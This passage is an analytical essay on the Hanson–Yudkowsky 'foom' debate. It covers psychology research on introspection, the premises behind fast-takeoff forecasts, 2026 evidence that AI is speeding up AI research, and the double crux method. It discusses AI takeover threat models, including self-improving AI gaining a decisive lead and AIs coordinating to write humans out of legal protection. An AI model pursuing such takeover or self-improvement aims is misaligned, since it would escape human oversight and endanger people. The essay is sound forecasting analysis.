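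Nisbett and Wilson had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they admitted their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also conceded that a cause such as the word pair may have been one of several, so a student who mentioned the box may have named a more important one. This is another form of Hanson's objection. Missing one of many influences is a smaller failure than not knowing why one believes something.

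*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) went further, arguing that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Other psychologists reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that the women did have access to their own reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the position of the stockings is a cause of the shoppers' decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. A shopper might accurately report comparing the weave and still not know why the last pair seemed best. This objection may defend introspection as philosophers understand it, but it doesn't help someone looking for a true rejection, which is by definition a cause.

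### Defending a choice one did not make

Group averages cannot show which shopper was mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, solved this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked the participant to explain the choice.

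Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 times (13%) that the face they had chosen was swapped for the one they had rejected. They detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting everyone who later said they had noticed. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had originally chosen, so some trace of that choice remained. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented this "choice blindness" as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited but no research programme was carrying on.

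In similar later experiments, described in Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), people choosing between consumer goods by taste and smell detected at most a third of the swaps. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) studied political opinions, which are closer to the foom debate. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, they secretly reversed some of people's answers to a political questionnaire before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. On the streets of Buenos Aires, 56 people noticed 53 of 131 altered answers. About 2,500 others had some answers altered online and let 55% of the changes stand.

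An earlier Swedish experiment of this kind had changed some people's voting intentions. In Argentina, nobody questioned in the street changed theirs. Online, 5% did, which was not significantly more than the 3.9% in a control group whose answers had not been altered. Several people said the questions had not touched on their real political beliefs. They could defend an opinion they had never expressed, but their votes seem to have depended on other things.

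It is less clear that people fail to notice the swaps. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews had ruled out participants merely being afraid to speak up. But in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about 10% of 87 adolescents spoke up at once, while more than half said afterwards they had noticed.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 people at a computer, each of whom saw eight swaps. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time and picked out 84% afterwards, with few false alarms. In the second, which used black-and-white faces, they reported 60% at the time but picked out only 43% later. In both experiments, their pupils widened after swaps they had not mentioned, as pupils do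 when people are surprised. Of the ten people in the first experiment who never mentioned a swap, nine had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen.

Grassi and colleagues therefore doubt that people are generally prone to choice blindness. Their study made swaps more often than the original 2005 study and used no sleight of hand, so many of the original participants may still have been fooled. Either way, a fluent and confident explanation is poor evidence that someone has given the real cause of their choice, since people can produce one for a choice they never made.

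### The feeling of being able to explain

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a different failure, the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

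Psychologists have suggested several causes. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people partly confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker "works" usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake information they could easily look up or get from an AI for their own knowledge.

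Explaining how a policy would work may make people less sure that they understand it without moderating their opinions. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who gave such explanations took less extreme positions on the policy. In later replications, two of them with 306 and 405 participants, people admitted to understanding the policy less well, but none of the key effects was statistically significant. Asking Yudkowsky to spell out each step of a foom might therefore have exposed gaps in the story without changing his estimate.

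### Experts on their own subject

Most of these experiments concern quick judgments about things that mattered little to the participants, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky had thought about their subject for years and written down much of their reasoning. A written argument can also become a cause of a belief, even if something else first suggested that belief.

Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies of professionals in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores and stockbrokers assessed shares. The researchers worked out statistically how much weight each expert gave to each piece of information, and compared this with the weights the expert reported. They found serious discrepancies, but in almost every study they also found at least some agreement, which was more than Nisbett and Wilson had found nearly anywhere else. Nisbett and Wilson attributed the agreement to training.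 A clinician is explicitly taught which scores indicate which diagnosis, and could probably have stated the weights before seeing any patients.

By this account, experts should know their own reasons best where their profession has clear rules and they get regular feedback on how well they follow those rules. Hanson had rules from growth economics for building a model, but none for deciding whether such a model still applies when machines can redesign minds. Yudkowsky's abstractions were largely his own, and he had no professional rules for using them. Neither man had feedback on past forecasts of takeoff.

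Expertise can also make people overestimate how well they can explain their subject. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil found that better-educated people accurately judged how well they could explain things in general, but overrated their ability to explain topics in the field they had studied most. After writing full explanations, they were surprised by how much they did not understand. This suggests that Hanson should have been most careful when he appealed to economics, and Yudkowsky when he appealed to how minds work.

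A true rejection also becomes harder to find as time passes. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations of a judgment to become less accurate and more stereotyped over time, because people forget what influenced them and substitute something plausible. Yudkowsky defined the true rejection by what happened at the first moment, which for both him and Hanson came years before the 2008 debate. They had a better chance of finding out what would change their minds at the time of the debate, which is what people look for in double crux, a later technique for resolving disagreements.

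## The premises that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky

On consecutive days in December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky each wrote down what they thought they were really disagreeing about. They named different things.

Yudkowsky blamed the disagreement on economic models. In a post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, he wrote that Hanson's models were full of "opaque agents", "little black boxes" much like people but more numerous and cheaper to build, teach and run. Yudkowsky could not believe in a future like that. He thought the world had changed completely when the first molecule copied itself and again when human intelligence appeared, and he expected a third such change once minds became thousands of times faster and much better designed.

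Hanson attributed the dispute to locality, the question of whether one AI project could get far ahead of the others. He divided a mind into its content (its many small modular features) and its architecture (its few most important and least modular ones). He imagined a large community of AI developers who follow common standards, share content and compete for customers. If AIs improve mainly by gathering more content, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but one project could hardly get far ahead. He suspected that the underlying disagreement was about how powerful architecture is and how quickly anyone could find insights into it.

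Between them, the two diagnoses contain four premises that Yudkowsky accepted and Hanson doubted:

- Architecture contributes more to intelligence than content does.
- An AI that improves itself gets strong returns.
- Projects cannot easily share their gains.
- Economic models fail once minds become faster or better designed.

If a foom requires all four premises and they are independent, someone who gives each a probability of 56% should give a foom about 10%, while someone who gives each 32% should give it about 1%. Four fairly mild differences could therefore produce the whole gap between the two men's figures. If the sceptic raised one premise from 32% to 56%, his estimate for a foom would rise to only 1.8%.

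Yudkowsky did not think his argument had this form. On 9 December he summarized it in three slogans: (1) computers will be doing the research that improves computers; (2) human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains but far more powerful, so small improvements must bring large gains; and (3) humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, whereas an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much computing power. He thought any one of these could produce a fast takeoff even if the others were false. For example, if three independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%, and refuting one only lowers it to 36%.

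But all three slogans are about speed, while Hanson wanted to know why competitors could not do the same thing at about the same time. Yudkowsky described several routes to a fast takeoff, but he still needed a separate argument that one project would keep the gains.

### Architecture or content

Hanson asked readers to imagine twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and gives the project just enough ability to find the next. Together, the insights would make the system about a million times as effective. He thought this would be nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

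Whether it is enough depends on how large a foom has to be, and the two men had given very different figures.

| Insights that each double ability | Total gain | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 times | Just above the low end of Yudkowsky's range before nanotechnology |
| 10 | 1,024 times | Yudkowsky's rough guess in 2011 at the number of insights needed |
| 20 | About a million times | The high end of Yudkowsky's range |
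| 67 | About 10<sup>20</sup> times | The growth Hanson thought Yudkowsky was predicting |

(Hanson equated twenty orders of magnitude with sixty doublings, but sixty doublings give only about eighteen.)

Yudkowsky's figures therefore imply that Hanson's twenty insights would take an AI to nanotechnology. But Hanson was measuring an AI's total capacity to get things done, roughly its economic output. He reasoned that in a world of billions of people, an AI able to take over would need about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person. Yudkowsky was thinking of improvements to the AI itself, and expected nanotechnology to supply much of the remaining capacity.

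Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights. He thought the ability to learn things mattered, not the number of things already known. At Jane Street in 2011, he gave six reasons to think that powerful insights remained undiscovered, and Hanson replied to each in a later post.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Brain chemistry could explain this, or able people marrying each other |
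| People make many characteristic errors of reasoning | Any mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in real choices |
| Humans completely outcompeted chimpanzees | Language let human culture pass a threshold, after which knowledge accumulated |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | Many humans cannot either, and they have the same brain architecture |
| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed more people and more communication, not different brains |
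| Researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on architecture | Most AI researchers collect small insights instead |

Hanson's replies show only that other explanations were possible. As evidence for his own view, he also pointed to studies finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. And he thought most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously".

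This premise mattered more to Hanson's estimate than to Yudkowsky's. Hanson had said the dispute came down to it, so evidence of many powerful insights in quick succession should have raised his 1% estimate. Yudkowsky could have granted that content matters a lot and still expected an AI to absorb it quickly. He agreed that an AI would need data, but thought it could get enough from a few programmers acting as teachers and, later, from a huge pool of electronic data.

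The two had already disagreed about a real system, Cyc. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from his earlier system, EURISKO, that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so his team entered facts about the world into Cyc by hand. Hanson found this promising. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing and that most of it was "bogus". By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. Today's leading AI systems do not draw on Cyc, and Yudkowsky's judgment of it was clearly better.

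Yudkowsky did much worse on hardware. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. Deep learning instead took off in 2012, when researchers used graphics processors to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. The computing power used in large training runs then doubled roughly every six months until 2020. That looks very much like Hanson's old methods applied more vigorously. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that with today's algorithms, researchers in 2008 could have got far on their own machines. Perhaps so, but anyone who took his view in 2008 would have been surprised by how much the next decade's progress depended on hardware.

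The evidence on content is more mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any human without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that accumulated human knowledge would be no obstacle to an AI. Hanson called it very weak evidence, since he had always allowed that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much content. Large language models later lent support to Hanson's view that content matters, because developers train them on a large share of everything people have written.

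Language models support Hanson's claim that a capable AI needs a vast amount of content. But he also assumed, without saying so, that content accumulates slowly and is spread across many developers who have to trade it. In fact, people had already put an enormous amount of it online, where one company could collect it in bulk. A single project could therefore get most of the content it needed, but this gave it no lasting advantage because its rivals could collect the same text.

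Language models are also much more general than Hanson's picture suggested. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that most of the value in tools comes from fairly specific ones and that intelligence would probably be similar. A single network can now write programs, translate and do mathematics. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, with GPT-3, "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer–Robin axis". The 2008 posts only partly support him. He predicted that a machine able to do biology research could also learn many other jobs, but he did not clearly predict that its architecture would be simple.

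### Returns to self-improvement

Both men had equations in which growth feeds on itself, but they disagreed about what would hold it back. Hanson thought a foom would need one feedback loop much stronger than everything working against it. Yudkowsky did not expect returns to diminish much until well past the human level. He argued that scientists spend most of their time on red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom, so the thinking involved in science could go at least a thousand times as fast.

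Changing this premise alone would have changed Yudkowsky's view more than Hanson's. If returns were weak, two of Yudkowsky's three slogans would fail, leaving only the sudden gain in hardware. Hanson's equations, however, could already produce explosive growth across the whole economy. Strong returns would have made him expect faster growth, but given him no particular reason to expect one project to win.

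Researchers have begun to measure the feedback. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

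AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
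3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, of twelvefold. Experiments could still hold the process back because of the square root in the second step. Even if AI made labour a hundred times as productive, algorithms would improve only ten times as fast unless computing power grew too. Cotra nevertheless thinks the acceleration could compound extremely rapidly.

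Tom Davidson, whose forecasting method appears above, breaks the feedback into stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he concludes that models add far more labour than he had thought. A doubled pace without a shortage of computing power also rules out the strictest bottlenecks some economists had proposed. But shortages could still appear later, so he only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. He was much surer that AI would soon fully automate AI research.

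In 2008 Yudkowsky asked whether better computers would speed up Intel's research tremendously or only a little. AI now speeds up AI research a great deal, which is much closer to the kind of recursion he described than anything Intel had. This is still consistent with Hanson's view, because his equations allow machine labour to accelerate growth. If the speedup were three times as likely when a foom is coming as when one is not, Hanson's probability of a foom would rise from 1% to about 3%, and Yudkowsky's from 10% to 25%. The speedup might be stronger evidence for a fast takeoff, but a local foom also requires that other projects fail to achieve the same acceleration.

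Most of the evidence comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every four months in METR's original results, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

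Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found that the three measures on which progress had sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train a model by rewarding correct answers. If people still have to decide which research is worth doing, AI cannot yet carry out the cycle of self-improvement that Yudkowsky described on its own.

Forecasters who followed AI closely did not expect this much acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thought anyone who was should ask what they had got wrong earlier.

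### Sharing between projects

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected each project's gains to stay with that project because different projects' AIs would be too different to share what they had learned. He could not imagine any two of the designs he had seen at conferences on general AI doing so. Even AIs with the same design, he thought, would have trouble sharing knowledge. If two of them each saw an apple for the first time and built further ideas on their separate concepts of it, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He thought the same obstacles would stop one AI from using improvements to another's source code.

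Hanson replied that a new technology usually appears in a wide variety of forms and then settles into one that later seems obvious. Some early cars, for example, ran on steam. He expected AI designs to converge and sharing to become easier as the technology matured. He also thought leaks and common standards would limit how far anyone could get ahead.

If Yudkowsky had accepted this, he should have substantially lowered his estimate for a local foom. But it would not have reassured him much, because he thought that many AIs sharing a takeoff could easily coordinate to write "statue-slow, defenseless" humans out of the legal system. Hanson answered that AIs would not want to threaten the institutions that protected humans, because they would rely on the same institutions to keep peace among themselves.

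Hanson would have had to change his mind about both sharing and content before he expected one project to pull ahead. Even if sharing were difficult, his view of content implied that a project unable to use other people's work would lack what it needed and probably fall behind.

His prediction of convergence has held up well. Almost all leading AI systems are neural networks, and most use a design called the transformer, so the same improvement can help with text, speech and images. Developers also reuse what models have learned by connecting language models to vision models, averaging the internal settings of related models, and training weaker models on the answers of stronger ones. The makers of some open models, which anyone can download, have copied abilities from closed models by training on their answers.

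People who have since judged the debate still disagree about this premise, partly because "sharing" can refer either to ideas about how to build AI or to what models learn. The ideas spread very easily, as Hanson expected, but what models learn is harder to transfer. Averaging models usually works only if they began training in the same way, and developers have mostly trained new models from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's account better. But shared ideas alone can keep rivals close together, so Hanson has the stronger argument on locality.

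Companies can also refuse to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such information would be useless to rivals if their systems were as incompatible as Yudkowsky expected. But as long as Anthropic keeps it secret, the gains may still stay inside one project. Yudkowsky had told Hanson in 2008 that a project could plausibly keep itself secure for two years.

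So far no company has pulled far ahead of the others, at least among the models the public can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote in November that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but was three points behind on another index. Leading companies have stronger unreleased models and can run their models with far more computing power than their customers can, so outsiders could miss a growing gap for a while.

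METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its competitors tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, so the difference may not mean that Anthropic is pulling away.

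The close race of November 2026 cannot show whether rivals would stay close if progress accelerated. Suppose a rival always reaches the leader's level three months later. At the old pace, that delay amounts to three months of progress. If progress becomes twice as fast, the same delay amounts to six months of progress at the old pace, and if it becomes 64 times as fast, sixteen years. For rivals to stay equally close in ability, their delay has to shrink by the same factor as progress speeds up. Hanson's forecast requires something like this.

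### Faster and better-designed minds

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's models treated different kinds of labour as interchangeable. He pointed out that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred researchers could do in a hundred years, though both add up to ten thousand researcher-years. Similarly, four chimpanzees do not equal one human, though their combined brain size is about the same as a human's. He thought that more minds, faster minds, bigger minds and better-designed minds would each follow a different law, and he expected bigger and better-designed ones to bring the largest gains.

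Hanson objected that he had discussed communities of faster emulations, and that speed is only one of the qualities that matter in a worker. On better designs, he said that economists have many models of how products improve, and that AIs might buy and sell parts of minds like any other product. He called the questions of how easily anyone could improve those parts, and how much those improvements would raise a mind's productivity, "exactly the debate we've been having".

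His answer makes the black boxes look less like a separate issue. An economic model can include better minds, but someone has to estimate their rate of improvement, which depends on architecture and returns to research. If Hanson had conceded that his models fail when minds change, he would have lost much of his reason for confidence. He would have had trouble defending a figure as low as 1%, but he would have had no reason to adopt Yudkowsky's figure in particular. If Yudkowsky had come to trust economic models of redesigned minds, he would have lost his main objection to Hanson's forecast but kept his own arguments for a foom.

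Cotra's analysis supports both men. She warns against picturing a tenfold gain as ten times as many researchers, because teams do not scale that well. She compares it to a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have matched the gain no matter how many people it hired. This is Yudkowsky's distinction between more minds and faster ones. But she calculates the gain's effect with an equation of the same general form as Hanson's, with labour and computing power as inputs. She could still use the standard model for faster workers, although she had to assume the strength of each input.

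Economists who apply such models to AI disagree about what to expect. The growth economist Charles I. Jones emphasises "weak links", tasks that machines cannot yet do and that slow everything else down. If machines did 90% of a job instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the job would still take a tenth of the original time. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his paper on AI and the economic future, Jones (2026) notes that American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. He thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. At 5%, output doubles about every 14 years, far slower than the doubling time of a week to a month that Hanson forecasts.

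*One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports a more dramatic view from another economist, Anton Korinek, who warns that full automation of AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Hanson had recommended economic abstractions because so many specialists had tested them, but those specialists can still reach very different forecasts. They disagree mainly about how soon machines will do the remaining tasks, and past economic growth offers little evidence about that.

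### Which tests they had accepted

Hanson and Yudkowsky had accepted hardly any of these outcomes as tests beforehand, so either can easily explain an awkward result afterwards, as Hanson did with AlphaGo Zero.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had at least recorded opposite expectations about which kind of machine intelligence would come first. Designed AI is now far ahead of brain emulation, so Yudkowsky was right about that. But Hanson had called this disagreement modest and left plenty of room for being wrong, and neither man had said that the outcome would change his estimate for a foom, so it justifies only a small update.

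Yudkowsky had accepted that it would count against him if programmers brought an AI up to human ability before it could improve itself. But language models now help to build their successors, and he could reply that the dangerous stage begins only when an AI can do the research without people, which nothing observed so far contradicts.

In his 2019 interview, Hanson described a test of how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much progress arrives in a few big steps instead of many small ones. He said his view of intelligence could change if lumpy innovations greatly improved a system's performance, or if the architecture of human brains differed in important ways from that of other primates' brains. He already accepted AlphaGo as a lump, but thought it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

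Hanson's forecast depended partly on how lumpy AI progress is, because lumpiness determines how much warning people will get. If human-level AI were on average two centuries away but could arrive in a single step, it would have about a one in 200 chance of arriving in any given year. If progress is smooth and people can tell that they are only halfway there, the chance for the next few years is much lower. Hanson thought the second case applied, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

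That forecast now looks far too long. By 2026 AI was doing enough research to speed up its own development, whereas Hanson had expected experienced researchers to recognise that they were nowhere near the goal. He was substantially wrong about timing, but that is weaker evidence about the claim he disputed in 2008, because Yudkowsky had not given a date then either, and a technology can arrive early without coming from a single project.

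Hanson's lumpiness test is harder to apply. The transformer is a single compact idea with very large effects, so it could count as the kind of innovation he asked for. But its performance grew over several years as developers added computing power, data and many smaller refinements, which is how he said big ideas usually work. Since he did not say how large a lump would have to be, both men can cite the transformer as evidence for their views.

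Experts can disagree even about whether a numerical threshold has been met. Anthropic's safety policy defined "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, whether the company observed this pace or only expected it. Cotra read METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. On 10 November 2026 the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen much of Anthropic's private data by then, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

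## Finding the crux in conversation

Hanson and Yudkowsky could have agreed during the debate on what would change their minds, which would have made later events easier to judge. Double crux is a technique for reaching that kind of agreement. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed it for its workshops on how to reason better.

A crux is a claim such that changing one's mind about it would change one's mind about the main question. Suppose Alice believes A and Bob does not. A double crux is another claim, B, that meets three conditions:

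- Alice believes B and Bob does not.
- If Alice learned that B was false, she would give up A.
- If Bob learned that B was true, he would accept A.

Alice and Bob then both expect A to be true if B is true and false if B is false. CFAR counts finding B as a success, even though neither claim is settled, because the two now agree about what A depends on. B should also be more concrete than A and easier to check. Whatever they find out about B, one of them will have to change their mind about A. If B were a crux only for Alice, evidence for B would change neither person's mind about A.

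The procedure in CFAR's handbook has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Define the terms and pick a specific case.
3. Look for cruxes, preferably alone at first, and then compare lists.
4. Imagine B turning out each way, and check that this really would change one's view of A.
5. Repeat, looking for a crux of B, until the disagreement comes down to something one can look up or test.

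CFAR lists four things that both people need. They must take seriously that they could be the one who is wrong, and assume that the other person reached a different view for understandable reasons. They must also believe the question has an answer, even if nobody can find it in practice, and be curious about that answer or at least about how the other person thinks. It helps if both have agreed to use the technique, because an angry opponent may take a request for underlying reasons as a trap. Hanson and Yudkowsky would have met these conditions better than most people who argue in public.

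### A dispute about school uniforms

In a fuller version of CFAR's example, Alice wants the local middle school to require uniforms and Bob does not. Alice says uniforms are good for children, and Bob says they make everyone look the same. They soon see that these claims are too vague, and narrow the question to whether this school should try uniforms for two years.

Each then writes down some reasons. Alice expects less teasing of poorer pupils, easier mornings and a smarter-looking school. Bob dislikes the cost and the loss of self-expression, and thinks children will compare phones and shoes instead. When they compare lists, Alice notices that her point about teasing contradicts Bob's point about phones. She says she would drop the idea if uniforms didn't reduce teasing, and Bob says he could put up with them if they did.

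Next they test these statements. Alice pictures a year in which uniforms don't reduce the teasing, and finds that easier mornings alone don't seem enough to justify a school rule. Bob pictures the teasing cut by half and notices that he would still object if a poor family had to pay £150 for the clothes, so what he told Alice was not quite true. Alice suggests that the school could supply the uniforms, and when Bob imagines that, his objection goes away.

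Their double crux is now the claim that free uniforms would greatly reduce teasing about clothes and money. They still disagree about it, but a nearby school introduced uniforms last year and surveys its pupils, so they decide to ask for the results.

### Many reasons, degrees of belief and false cruxes

Alice and Bob were lucky that one claim mattered so much to both of them. Hanson had objected to the idea of a single true rejection because many factors can add up to an estimate, and the same objection applies to cruxes. CFAR mentions people who each have about eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. A person with eight such reasons changes her mind only after losing four of them, and there are 70 different sets of four she could lose.

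In such cases, CFAR advises the pair to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best. This is sensible, but they no longer have a single claim to investigate, which was the method's main attraction. Bob does at least learn that he has to refute four of Alice's reasons, and that she is not being stubborn when she keeps her view after he refutes one.

Another difficulty is that evidence usually shifts a probability by degrees instead of turning belief into disbelief. Suppose Alice is 80% sure of B and Bob only 20% sure. They agree that A has a probability of 70% if B is true and 40% if B is false. Alice's probability for A is then 64% and Bob's is 46%. If they learn that B is true, both move to 70%, and if they learn it is false, both move to 40%. Either way, their disagreement about A ends, even though neither is certain about it.

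In this example, finding out whether B is true may settle what to do, even though it does not settle A. CFAR recommends arguing about actions where possible. Suppose Alice and Bob are deciding whether to fund a project that is worthwhile only if A is more likely than not. B is then a double crux for the decision, because one answer about B takes Alice below 50% on A and the other takes Bob above it. Hanson and Yudkowsky would have found this harder, because they already agreed that someone should work on Friendly AI. They would have had to ask how much of the world's attention the foom scenario deserved.

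People also name false cruxes. The fourth step should expose some of them, as it exposed Bob's. But it depends on people predicting their own reactions, and the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them show why such reports shouldn't be trusted too far. As Sabien acknowledges in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, two people may check B conclusively and one of them may find that his belief in A hasn't shifted. This at least exposes the false crux, provided they can check B soon. A false crux about how AI would develop over the following decades could have gone undetected for most of Hanson's and Yudkowsky's careers.

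A reader who commented on Sabien's chapter had a more practical complaint. He had tried the technique with several people on a question none of them knew enough to answer, as if people with no medical knowledge were debating whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched one another's beliefs for a testable claim when they would have done better to read a textbook. Two people can agree on a crux and both be wrong about what the question depends on.

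### Whether it works

There is little evidence that double crux works. Sabien wrote that the technique had had some preliminary success but "has yet to receive formal study". CFAR thought even clumsy attempts seemed to improve understanding and reduce conflict. But its experience comes mostly from people who taught or chose to learn the technique, and CFAR reported no comparison with similar people who discussed the same questions without it.

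Even if those conversations went better, the search for cruxes may not have been the reason. People who agree to use double crux also agree to slow down, define their terms and stop trying to win. A good trial would have some pairs do all of that without looking for cruxes. It would also settle some of the claims people had named as cruxes, to see whether they changed their minds as they had said they would.

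### What Hanson and Yudkowsky tried

The two men had no such procedure in 2008, but several of their posts had the same purpose. On 19 November, in "The First World Takeover", Yudkowsky checked whether they disagreed about the origin of life. Hanson added only that life had probably begun before the Earth did. Yudkowsky replied that he had expected them to disagree about interpretation or emphasis, not the history. Hanson joked that 21 years of marriage had taught him not to pick fights about tone or emphasis when there were clearer disagreements to find.

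But the interpretation was what mattered. Yudkowsky had described a handful of atoms taking over the world, with no outsiders to share their improvements with, and he thought the arrival of self-improving AI would be an event on that scale. Three weeks later, Hanson asked why anyone should accept the origin of life as a comparison. The post had usefully established that the facts of history were not a crux. If Yudkowsky had then asked whether Hanson would raise his estimate if he accepted the comparison, they might have found their real disagreement in November.

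In "AI Go Foom," Hanson tried to write out Yudkowsky's argument. In Hanson's version, a machine can rewrite its own code and redesign its hardware, so it can improve itself more than a human brain can. The smarter it gets, the faster it improves. With a large enough advantage in growth rate, a single computer could go from below human level to taking over the world in a few days.

In his replacement, Yudkowsky proposed fitting curves to all past optimisation, including the rare innovations that had improved the optimiser itself, and then applying the same curves to an AI that fed its ideas back into its own design. The result would be either flat or a foom, depending on whether the AI was above a threshold. Hanson had left out both the historical curves and the threshold.

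The attempt still produced a possible crux. Hanson saw that Yudkowsky's argument depended on separating innovations that improve the optimiser from all others, and he pointed out that economists also study which innovations raise growth rates. But in that exchange, neither man said what he would conclude if the distinction did not match the record.

By 9 December, Hanson was trying to describe Yudkowsky's whole outlook. In "Two Visions of Heritage", he contrasted it with his own view that useful content accumulates slowly, as competition passes it down from cells to minds to economies. He attributed to Yudkowsky the view that a team of geniuses will build an AI that works everything out from scratch and forever loves whatever the team wants it to love. Yudkowsky rejected this description, and Hanson offered to correct any errors Yudkowsky pointed out.

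In his first reply, however, Yudkowsky mostly asked whether Hanson would mind if future minds came to value different things. Hanson gave the example of emulations that are only mildly upset at dying because many recent copies of them survive, and said this didn't seem terrible to him. They had found a real disagreement about which futures would be good, but it had no bearing on whether a foom would happen.

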